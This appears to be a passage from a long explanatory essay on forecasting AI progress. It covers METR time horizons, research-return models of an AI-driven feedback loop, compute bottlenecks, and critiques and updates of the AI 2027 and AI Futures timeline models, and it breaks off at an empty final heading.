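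*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) argues from this that time horizon must eventually grow superexponentially, because AI systems will at some point outperform people on tasks of every length. Their time horizon will then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, gives a second reason in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Someone who can do a hundred-year project probably needs few new skills to do a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks means learning many different things. Lifland expects b to fall gradually before the horizon becomes infinite, and thinks this hasn't started yet.

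The argument has a gap, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. A curve fitted to the results of METR's human testers puts their success rate at about 22% on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long tasks. An AI system could beat those testers at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon. Lifland avoids the problem by assuming that a person with unlimited time always finishes, which makes the conclusion depend on a definition. Even if we accept the definition, "eventually" could mean 2027 or 2053.

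An infinite horizon would also be weak evidence of abilities that METR's tasks don't test. Ord mentions creativity, learning on the job and learning from few examples. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much real work involves other people and goals that change along the way. Time horizon also measures the duration of tasks, whereas singular growth requires generation times to shrink towards zero. A system that can work for a century without a mistake does not necessarily build its successor any sooner.

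So time horizon could grow superexponentially without any feedback loop. In the AI Futures model, the upward bend is separate from any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

### Measuring against people

One proposal accounts for human failures by comparing the AI system with people instead of using a fixed success rate. It defines the horizon as the task length below which the system succeeds more often than humans do. For GPT-5 this is about 4.5 hours, which is longer than its 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. The human testers' own 50% horizon is 98 minutes.

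Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with about every seven for the 50% horizon over the same period. It also has a natural route to infinity. If a_h and b_h are the human values of a and b, the human-relative horizon is

2^((a − a_h)/(b − b_h)) minutes

which becomes infinite when b falls to the human value of about 0.39, provided the AI system is also better at short tasks. The ordinary horizon becomes infinite only when b falls all the way to zero.

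Claude Opus 4.5 came close to the human value, with b at about 0.40. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR has warned that its testers had weak incentives to do well. If better-motivated people would complete 50% of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the figure for Opus 4.5 falls from 444 billion minutes to 36. The projected date at which AI overtakes people on tasks of all lengths moves less, from around mid-2026 to the end of that year or into 2027.

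This is a real example of a coordinate singularity. The measure had almost reached infinity with Opus 4.5 because two noisy slopes happened to be nearly equal, and it relied on extrapolating to tasks so long that both people and AI would almost always fail at them. Comparing AI with people is sensible, but this comparison needs much better human data before we can learn anything from its growth rate.

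### Time or effective compute on the horizontal axis

The answer also depends on the horizontal axis. METR plots time horizon against calendar time, but the AI Futures Project plots it against the logarithm of effective compute. On the AI Futures Project's chart, growth is superexponential if effective compute has to grow by a smaller factor for each doubling of the time horizon than for the last, whether or not the doubling takes less time.

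Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute, and each later doubling takes 10% less than the one before. By the D/s formula, infinitely many doublings then fit into 3.3 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. If each doubling takes only 1% less than the one before, an infinite horizon requires 33 orders of magnitude, and growth is exponential for practical purposes.

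Growth in the horizon can be superexponential when plotted against effective compute but not against calendar time, or the reverse. If effective compute grew 10% more slowly with every doubling of the horizon, the calendar chart would show a straight line. The expected slowdown in spending and hiring could have roughly this effect. If AI research instead made effective compute grow faster and faster, the calendar chart would bend upwards even if each doubling still took the same amount of effective compute.

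Forecasters largely agree about METR's data. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that people "strongly disagree" about the shape of the curve against effective compute, and that this disagreement leads to vastly different predictions. In the December 2025 version of their model, Kokotajlo's estimate for AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff moved from 2029 to 2034 when he changed only the growth assumption, from superexponential to exponential.

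More of the same data would not necessarily settle the disagreement. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that his belief that the trend will eventually bend upward barely depends on past measurements. He gave superexponential growth a weight of 45% in the model behind the AI 2027 scenario and about 90% in the newer one, and he sets its strength mainly by judging how much harder tasks of one length are than tasks of another. Someone with different intuitions could fit the past data about as well and predict that the time horizon becomes infinite in 2045.

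*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the opposing view. OpenAI's research computing power and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, and in the paper's model the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. The model therefore predicts no bend, and slower growth in computing power slows the horizon's growth in proportion. Seven years of parallel growth fit this view well, but they can't rule out a bend at horizons no model has yet reached.

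### Which measure could carry the test

Time horizon is the best-known candidate measure and probably the weakest. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Lee reports that its estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or 20. Paying a programmer to attempt a 160-hour task once would cost METR at least $8,000, and METR would have to find programmers willing to take a month off work. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would give up measuring by 2027, leaving nobody able to tell a steady exponential from a horizon shooting towards infinity. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

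ECI should last longer because Epoch AI can keep adding harder tests. A clear upward bend in ECI would be worth taking seriously, but the tests themselves could also cause one. Lewis shows that newer tests separate models more sharply and suspects that this explains some of the acceleration in 2024.

Effective compute has a true zero, so its percentage growth is meaningful, and it is close to the quantity that most models of the feedback loop use. But it measures inputs, so it might grow enormously while AI remains poor at work whose quality is hard to grade automatically. For this reason, Ord doubts that even infinite effective compute would guarantee superhuman ability in every area. Efficiency and capability can also grow at quite different rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that efficiency on a fixed set of tasks improves about 2.5-fold a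 year, while the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

Economic output is the measure people have most reason to care about, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, but they are slow to reflect changes in AI. AI coding agents have changed how programmers work, but any effect on total employment is still hard to see. Accelerating world output by 2030 would be strong evidence, but a lack of acceleration could simply mean that businesses take years to reorganise.

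The last measure is research speed, or how many times faster research goes because of AI. It has a natural baseline of 1, which means no help, and is directly relevant to generation time. Lifland and colleagues now prefer a version of it, the speed-up in coding, to time horizon. But it is hard to measure. METR's study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, probably an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, while Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about four times on average. A constant bias would distort a growth rate less than a level, so regular surveys with the same questions might still be useful. Even so, faster research doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the remaining ideas may be harder to find. The most convincing result would be a research speed-up that kept growing while the rise in ECI, on a stable set of tests, also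 accelerated.

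## The feedback loop that could make AI progress accelerate

AI companies have kept progress going mainly by adding chips and researchers, and steady growth in both is enough to explain exponential progress. For progress to become superexponential, better AI has to speed up the research that produces the next AI by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

### Why hiring more researchers is not enough

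Most recent models of this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is usually the efficiency of software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given chip. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the flow of results. The exponent β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

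growth rate of A = δL^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, the bottom of the fraction keeps growing and progress slows. If the number grows by a constant percentage each year, the growth rate of A settles where the top and bottom grow equally fast. At that point, A grows λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is the research return r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

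If r is 1.5 and a company doubles its research staff every year, its software improves 2.8-fold a year (one and a half doublings) for as long as the hiring lasts. Hiring at a higher constant rate would make progress faster, but still exponential. For progress to be superexponential, the staff's growth rate would have to keep rising, and the company would soon run out of people to hire.

### When AI supplies the labour

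AI researchers are different, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows what follows with a single substitution. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. If the stock of chips is fixed, growth is superexponential exactly when λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1. In that case the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, though a minimum generation time would prevent that. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the condition as whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, without adding chips, at least doubles the quality of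 the algorithms.

Forethought, a research institute in Oxford that studies the effects of AI, published Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in 2025. In the paper's example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of progress doubles the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, and four after the next doubling. The outcome depends on how many papers each further doubling takes. In the table, each doubling takes either three times as many papers as the one before (r = 0.63) or one and a half times as many (r = 1.7).

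| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (r = 0.63) | Months | Papers needed (r = 1.7) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 5th | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. With r = 0.63, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and five doublings take more than two years. With r = 1.7, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so five doublings take about six months, and all the later ones would fit into the following two months.

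In general, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r−1)) times as long as the last. For a given r, λ doesn't affect whether progress speeds up, only how sharply. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the infinite series of doublings takes 2.7 months when λ is 1 and 4.8 months when λ is 0.5.

Progress can be fast even if the feedback loop is too weak to accelerate it. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in ten months even though progress keeps slowing. They guess that leading AI systems now improve by a similar amount each year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

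### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the central estimate of r was 1.4. Eth and Davidson collect this and several other estimates.

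| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Computing hardware | about 7 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |

The figure of 4 for algorithms in general is very rough. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by around 7% a year. The figure is the first rate divided by the second.

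A feedback loop can accelerate progress even while ideas are getting harder to find, because an explosion fizzles if β is greater than λ, and harder-to-find ideas show only that β is above zero. In chip design, economists have shown that research needs ever more people to keep up the same pace, yet r stayed far above 1. People often argue from such trends that a feedback loop must fizzle out. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar verdict on AI, since each unit of progress now takes more resources than the last and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. These trends don't establish that β is greater than λ.

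For AI software, Eth and Davidson adjust the image-recognition figure upwards. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains made after training, such as better prompts and tools, which might double r. New capabilities might double it again, because most of the estimates count only gains in efficiency. Eth and Davidson settle on a range of 1 to 4, then cut it to 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments each year. These adjustments are judgements, and they matter a great deal because the final range extends both below and above 1.

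A later estimate, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), counts chips as part of research effort from the start. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments all triple every year, which gives r = 1, exactly at the threshold. But estimates of efficiency growth for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5 to 10 times a year, and at 10 times a year r would be 2.1. Nobody outside the AI companies knows which figure is right, because the companies have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024.

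### How fast and how far

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates what happens after AI takes over all the research, with the stock of chips fixed. The results depend heavily on r and on the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over.

We can see why from the formula for doubling times. Eth and Davidson think software efficiency now doubles about every six months. If automation made progress six times faster, the first doubling would take a month. With λ = 1, a thousandfold improvement would take a little over six months if r = 1.2 and about two years if r = 0.8. Either would be a huge change, but progress would accelerate only with r = 1.2, and we can't tell from current evidence which value is closer to the truth.

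How far the feedback loop could go depends on how much software can improve before it reaches a limit. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that there is room for about 13 orders of magnitude of improvement, or a factor of ten trillion. This number deserves little weight because it is a guess about technology that doesn't exist yet. But the thousandfold improvement in the example would use only three of the 13 orders of magnitude, so the guess could be many orders of magnitude too high and still leave room for an explosion.

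AI could also design better chips and, together with robots, build more of them. These loops are slower because they involve factories, but they can reinforce the software loop. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) have worked out a general condition for when several technologies that speed one another up will accelerate, which Cunningham and colleagues use in their model. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in software makes software research 0.8% faster, and a 1% improvement in chips does the same for chip research. Progress in each would slow down on its own, because 0.8 is below 1. Now suppose that a 1% improvement in either technology also makes research on the other 0.3% faster. When both improve by 1%, research on each goes 1.1% faster, so progress in both accelerates. With more than two technologies, progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix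 of these numbers is above 1.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds the same effect between companies. If laboratories learn enough from one another's improvements, the industry can cross the threshold while every company is still below it. An estimate of r below 1 for one company's software could therefore miss an industry-wide acceleration.

In another feedback loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening inside AI companies. The expected slowdown in spending around 2030 would weaken this loop in particular.

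### Experiments need chips

The most important objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A million extra AI researchers may achieve little if their experiments all have to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

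How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits total research output, however much the other grows. Suppose the two inputs start out equally important, the stock of chips stays fixed, and AI increases research labour a millionfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
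|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 250,000 times |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the explosion ends almost immediately. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how companies respond when researchers become more expensive relative to chips. If companies readily switch to chips, the two are good substitutes.

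Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model and got opposite results. In the basic version, labour and computing power are substitutes, which would allow an explosion. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they are complements, which would probably prevent one. Data from four companies over eleven years isn't enough to show which version is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

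Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also check every experiment for bugs, stop it as soon as the result was clear, or work on prompts, tools and other improvements that need few chips.

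These are good reasons to expect some substitution, but they don't show that there would be enough. Past researchers may have found improvements easily because each new generation of chips let them try methods that nobody could test before. With a fixed stock of chips, these easy discoveries would run out. If labour and chips contribute equally and the elasticity is 1, holding chips fixed halves r, the same reduction that Eth and Davidson apply to their range. With a lower elasticity, r would keep falling as AI labour became more plentiful.

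### The slowest step

The objection applies more generally, because research has many steps and speeding up some of them doesn't speed up the rest. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the easy part, then stalls unless AI can also improve the hard part. AI may be best at work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and worse at inventing new kinds of model.

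Some sceptics expect friction of this kind at every stage. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more agents and computing power a company uses on a problem, the more effort it loses to repetition. It draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which further progress becomes harder as scientists understand more about intelligence.

A lack of suitable training data could slow the feedback loop. AI can generate its own mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers check out, and train on them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes this approach as fairly effective for mathematics and code, but it is much harder where nobody can check the answer quickly. AI might therefore keep getting better at improving algorithms without getting much better at ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility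 in their model, where accelerating algorithmic efficiency can make effective compute grow superexponentially without GDP doing the same.

The usual reply is that people and AI systems turn their attention to whichever step is holding up the rest. This is convincing for steps that need more thought, but much less so for steps that need more time, chips or data from the outside world. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) reviews the possible bottlenecks, does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and concludes that we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

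Training itself may also be the slowest step. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but not prevent it. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient, a company can use part of the gain to train three times faster and the rest to train a model on ten times as much effective compute. It can also improve a model without retraining it. But any gain used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model more capable, and if some minimum training time remains, the generation time can't fall below it.

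### Whether acceleration could last

Thorstad objects that an intelligence explosion needs hyperbolic growth (p above 1) to continue over a great many doublings, which he considers a very strong assumption. An estimate of r from the past decade supports this assumption only for software like that of the past decade. Genewein and colleagues agree that the assumption is strong, and add that friction in finite natural systems usually slows growth long before it reaches a singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. World population followed this pattern.

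Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do. But they see no reason for that limit to be just above human ability. Humans were the first animals clever enough to do science, and it would be a coincidence if they were also close to the cleverest thing possible. The first AI systems that can do all AI research will probably also use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for improvement.

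Thorstad's objection is strong against the prediction that the curve will come anywhere near infinity, but weaker against the forecast of a thousandfold improvement in a year, because that forecast needs r to stay above 1 for only about ten doublings.

### How strong the loop is now

The present loop is much weaker than the one we have mostly described so far, because AI doesn't yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength on the ECI scale. Gaining one point takes software that is about 15% more efficient, so with r = 1 the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Their estimate of the actual gain, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, is about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. That makes the loop about 60% as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself, and it seems to be getting stronger.

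This rough calculation is sensitive to its inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the loop would already be strong enough.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the terms above, his estimate implies that each ECI point makes research only 1.5% to 3% more productive.

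Part of his case is that AI still needs a lot of help with real research. Of the research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person less than 15 minutes, models completed only 86% without human intervention. Their time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, compared with three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. A graph from Anthropic showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research and development tasks, but completing none autonomously.

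Naam also argues that returns diminish at every step of the loop. A better model speeds up research less than one might hope, and faster research then produces less improvement than it used to. These losses multiply, so if each of three steps passed on half of the gain, the loop would have an eighth of the strength it needed, which is within Naam's range.

Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* describes another diminishing return. Running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but in experiments it helps much less with harder problems, and the gains may stop altogether. In effect, λ is lower for copies of an AI than for people. If so, historical estimates of r are too high. An r of 1.4 would become 0.7 if λ were half as large. But companies can also use better software to make each AI researcher faster or more capable, which avoids some of the duplication.

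Another method that Cunningham and colleagues describe shows which inputs matter most. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and running a model suggest that one extra ECI point is equivalent to having roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on research as a whole depends on how much of the budget is spent on running those AI researchers. This table assumes r = 1.

| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | Gain in research productivity per ECI point | Strength needed, compared with now |
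|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% to 3% | 5 to 10 times greater |
| 50% | 7.5% to 15% | 1 to 2 times greater |
| 100% | 15% to 30% | Already enough |

A share of 10% gives the same range as Naam's. The share therefore affects the answer more than any other input, and no company has published it. Naam is right that even fully autonomous AI would face diminishing returns, but moving from 10% to 100% would make the loop ten times stronger with the diminishing returns unchanged. The share could not reach 100% while AI researchers still needed chips for experiments. If experiments took half the budget, the loop would be at or just below the threshold, so the outcome would again depend on whether AI labour can replace computing power.

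The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the automation of AI research to come suddenly. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a famous open problem in 2026. He thinks persistence and a wide search for easy improvements will work in both fields. OpenAI's data on short tasks are evidence against the idea that AI research has already been automated, but weaker evidence about how soon it could be.

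The speed of progress alone would not show whether the loop had become self-sustaining. Burtsev shows that higher spending can produce rapid progress even when the feedback is weak, and that a loop can cross the threshold before any acceleration becomes visible. *Iron Makes Iron* describes a dispute over whether AI or spending on chips explains the faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic. It would help to know how the share of spending on AI researchers is changing. One clue comes from OpenAI, which reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

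## Forecasts that rely on superexponential growth and forecasts that do not

We don't yet have enough evidence to tell whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself, so anyone who puts a date on very capable AI has to assume an answer. Some of the best-known forecasts assume superexponential growth and would give later dates without it. Others predict very capable AI from a steady trend.

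### The model behind AI 2027

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over all the coding at the leading American company in early 2027. By the end of that year, the AI is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at every cognitive task. When the team began writing, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, expected AGI in 2027. By publication, his median (the date by which he thought AGI was as likely as not to exist) had moved to 2028.

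The story came with a model for forecasting when a superhuman coder will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI system worth as much to a company as 30 copies of every programmer it employs, each as good as the best one and working 30 times faster. The simpler version of the model starts with METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, taken to be 15 minutes, and extends it to the length needed for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland thought the horizon would have to reach ten years, while a colleague thought a month and a half would be enough.

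The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and after that the model allows for different curves. Lifland told AXRP that he gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to something slower. He thought the trend would probably bend upwards, but he knew of little data to support that and many people disagreed. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so by the D/s formula the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

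The model then brings the date forward, because it assumes that AI speeds up AI research as it improves. *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the AI Futures Project's replacement for this model, reports that the old model with median settings gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The old model therefore still forecasts a superhuman coder without superexponential growth, but 20 months later, which is too late for the story's timetable because it needs coding to be automated by early 2027.

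### Titotal's critique

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the superexponential curve forces an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is now or needs to become. Titotal derived the curve's equation and found that neither quantity affects the date at which the curve reaches infinity.

This table uses the model's first doubling time of 4.5 months and 167 working hours per month, and leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research.

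| Horizon at the start | Horizon required | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

In the last row, the AI starts 60 billion times worse. Exponential growth takes more than 19 years from there, but superexponential growth takes only eight months longer than it did from a 15-minute starting point. A Reddit user tried the same 60-billion-times-worse start in the real simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median, however, moved to 2035, presumably because about half the simulated runs used other curves.

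Someone who believes that time horizons will become infinite could accept all this, because the exact threshold shouldn't matter much on a curve that shoots upwards. But the date then depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10%, and the team had given no reason for choosing 10% and no range of uncertainty around it. Lifland later told AXRP that the choice was crude and that the number had seemed roughly reasonable.

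METR's 11 data points are not enough to determine which superexponential curve is right. Titotal fitted two such curves to them about equally well, but one gives an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gives a horizon of a few months.

Titotal also pointed out that the model's "exponential" version is superexponential, because it includes the speed-up from AI research. Run backwards, the formula for that speed-up implied that research had accelerated much more since 2022 than the 3–30% one of the forecasters had estimated.

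The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticisms but admits a few mistakes. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They still found titotal's alternative less plausible, and they thought the case for superexponential growth was stronger at long time horizons than at short ones. Their position is reasonable, but it is a judgement about task difficulty, and the two sides ended the dispute relying on different intuitions.

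Lifland told AXRP that he later found a larger problem in how the model handled AI research. If AI doubled the speed of research, the model permanently doubled the rate of progress, even though further improvements would become harder to find.

### How reality compared with the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

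The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix bugs in real software, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best AI model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The 80% time horizon almost exactly followed a central path from the forecasting model, but it grew at only 66% of the pace shown on a graph the team had shared widely. Titotal had noticed that this graph didn't come from the forecasting model, and Lifland agreed.

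The rise from automated coding to superintelligence takes a year in the scenario. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and hiring to slow, which would delay the rise to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Stretching the dates like this assumes that the scenario has the right shape and only its speed is wrong. The grades can't test the shape, because nine months after the start the model's exponential curve gives a horizon of 60 minutes and its superexponential curve gives 65, a difference much too small for METR to detect. Most of the scenario's acceleration comes in 2027, so results from 2025 can show that the early part was roughly right but provide almost no evidence about the explosion.

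### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the old model with a larger one, the AI Futures Model, which follows AI research through three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace a company's whole coding staff. This is easier to achieve than a superhuman coder because the AI only has to match the existing staff. The model again extends METR's time horizon, but against effective compute, so slower growth in chips or hiring makes the forecast date later and AI's help with research makes it earlier. The model also allows each doubling of the horizon to need less effective compute than the last.

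The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all of a company's AI research at least as well as its best people. An Automated Coder still lacks research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from their results. Better coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, but with a fixed number of chips it soon has more code than it can test. Better taste still helps at that point, because the company gets more out of every experiment.

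In the third stage, the research no longer needs people, and the forecasters ask whether improvements in AI's research taste alone could make progress accelerate. Suppose a tenfold gain in software efficiency improves that taste enough to make each experiment 10^m times as valuable, and the next tenfold gain takes 10^β times as much accumulated research. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The ratio m/β plays the same role here as the research return r.

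With the model's median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the one before, although in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter. The model also includes a growing supply of chips, so AI can become superintelligent even when improvements in research taste alone would not be enough. Lifland put the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years.

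Superexponential growth therefore enters the model in two places. The Automated Coder arrives later if the time horizon grows only exponentially. If gains from research taste do not accelerate, the fastest explosions disappear, but the median case hardly changes because it never included accelerating gains.

With Lifland's median settings, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model forecast one in December 2031. About two years of the delay came from reducing the effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The forecasters attribute about a year each to new estimates of the time-horizon trend, slower growth in chips and staff, and the computing power that experiments need. Both models assumed superexponential growth in this comparison, so the delay came from other changes. It was three times as long as the delay that removing superexponential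 growth from the old model would have caused.

Removing superexponential growth from the new model delays Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, but only if the time horizon returns to a slower long-run trend. If the time horizon keeps doubling about every four months, as it has recently, plain exponential growth gives 2030, a delay of about one year. A faster exponential can therefore give a date close to the superexponential one, so a forecaster who is wrong about superexponential growth might still have roughly the right date.

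### Three updates in 2026

By April the forecast dates had moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This removed about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate. Both changes would have brought the date forward even on an exponential curve.

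In August the group looked for something other than time horizon to extrapolate. Nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite number is right. Disagreement about the bend was just as damaging, because METR researcher Thomas Kwa had found that its setting alone could move the model's forecast for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 (*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, 2026). Time horizon was also becoming harder to measure, since the best models could already do nearly all of METR's enlarged set of tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

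The group's preferred replacement was coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives programmers. The forecasters subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and assume that the remainder doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. On these estimates, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

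This method is much less sensitive to its threshold than to its other two inputs. Requiring an uplift of 40 instead of 20 delays the forecast date by only five months. But if the doubling time is 7 months, the date moves to early 2029, and if the current uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range METR measured, it moves to about May 2029. The full model lets the doublings speed up as AI gets close to automating all coding, but Lifland and colleagues think this speedup matters far less here than it did for time horizon.

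They also tried a forecast based on revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the ECI scale. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he guessed those inputs and the group admits that it may have leaned towards the answers it already believed. Still, the forecast had become more robust, since two of the three methods no longer depended on strongly superexponential growth.

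From August onwards, all these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a deliberate slowdown would not prove them wrong.

### Why the November update moved to 2027

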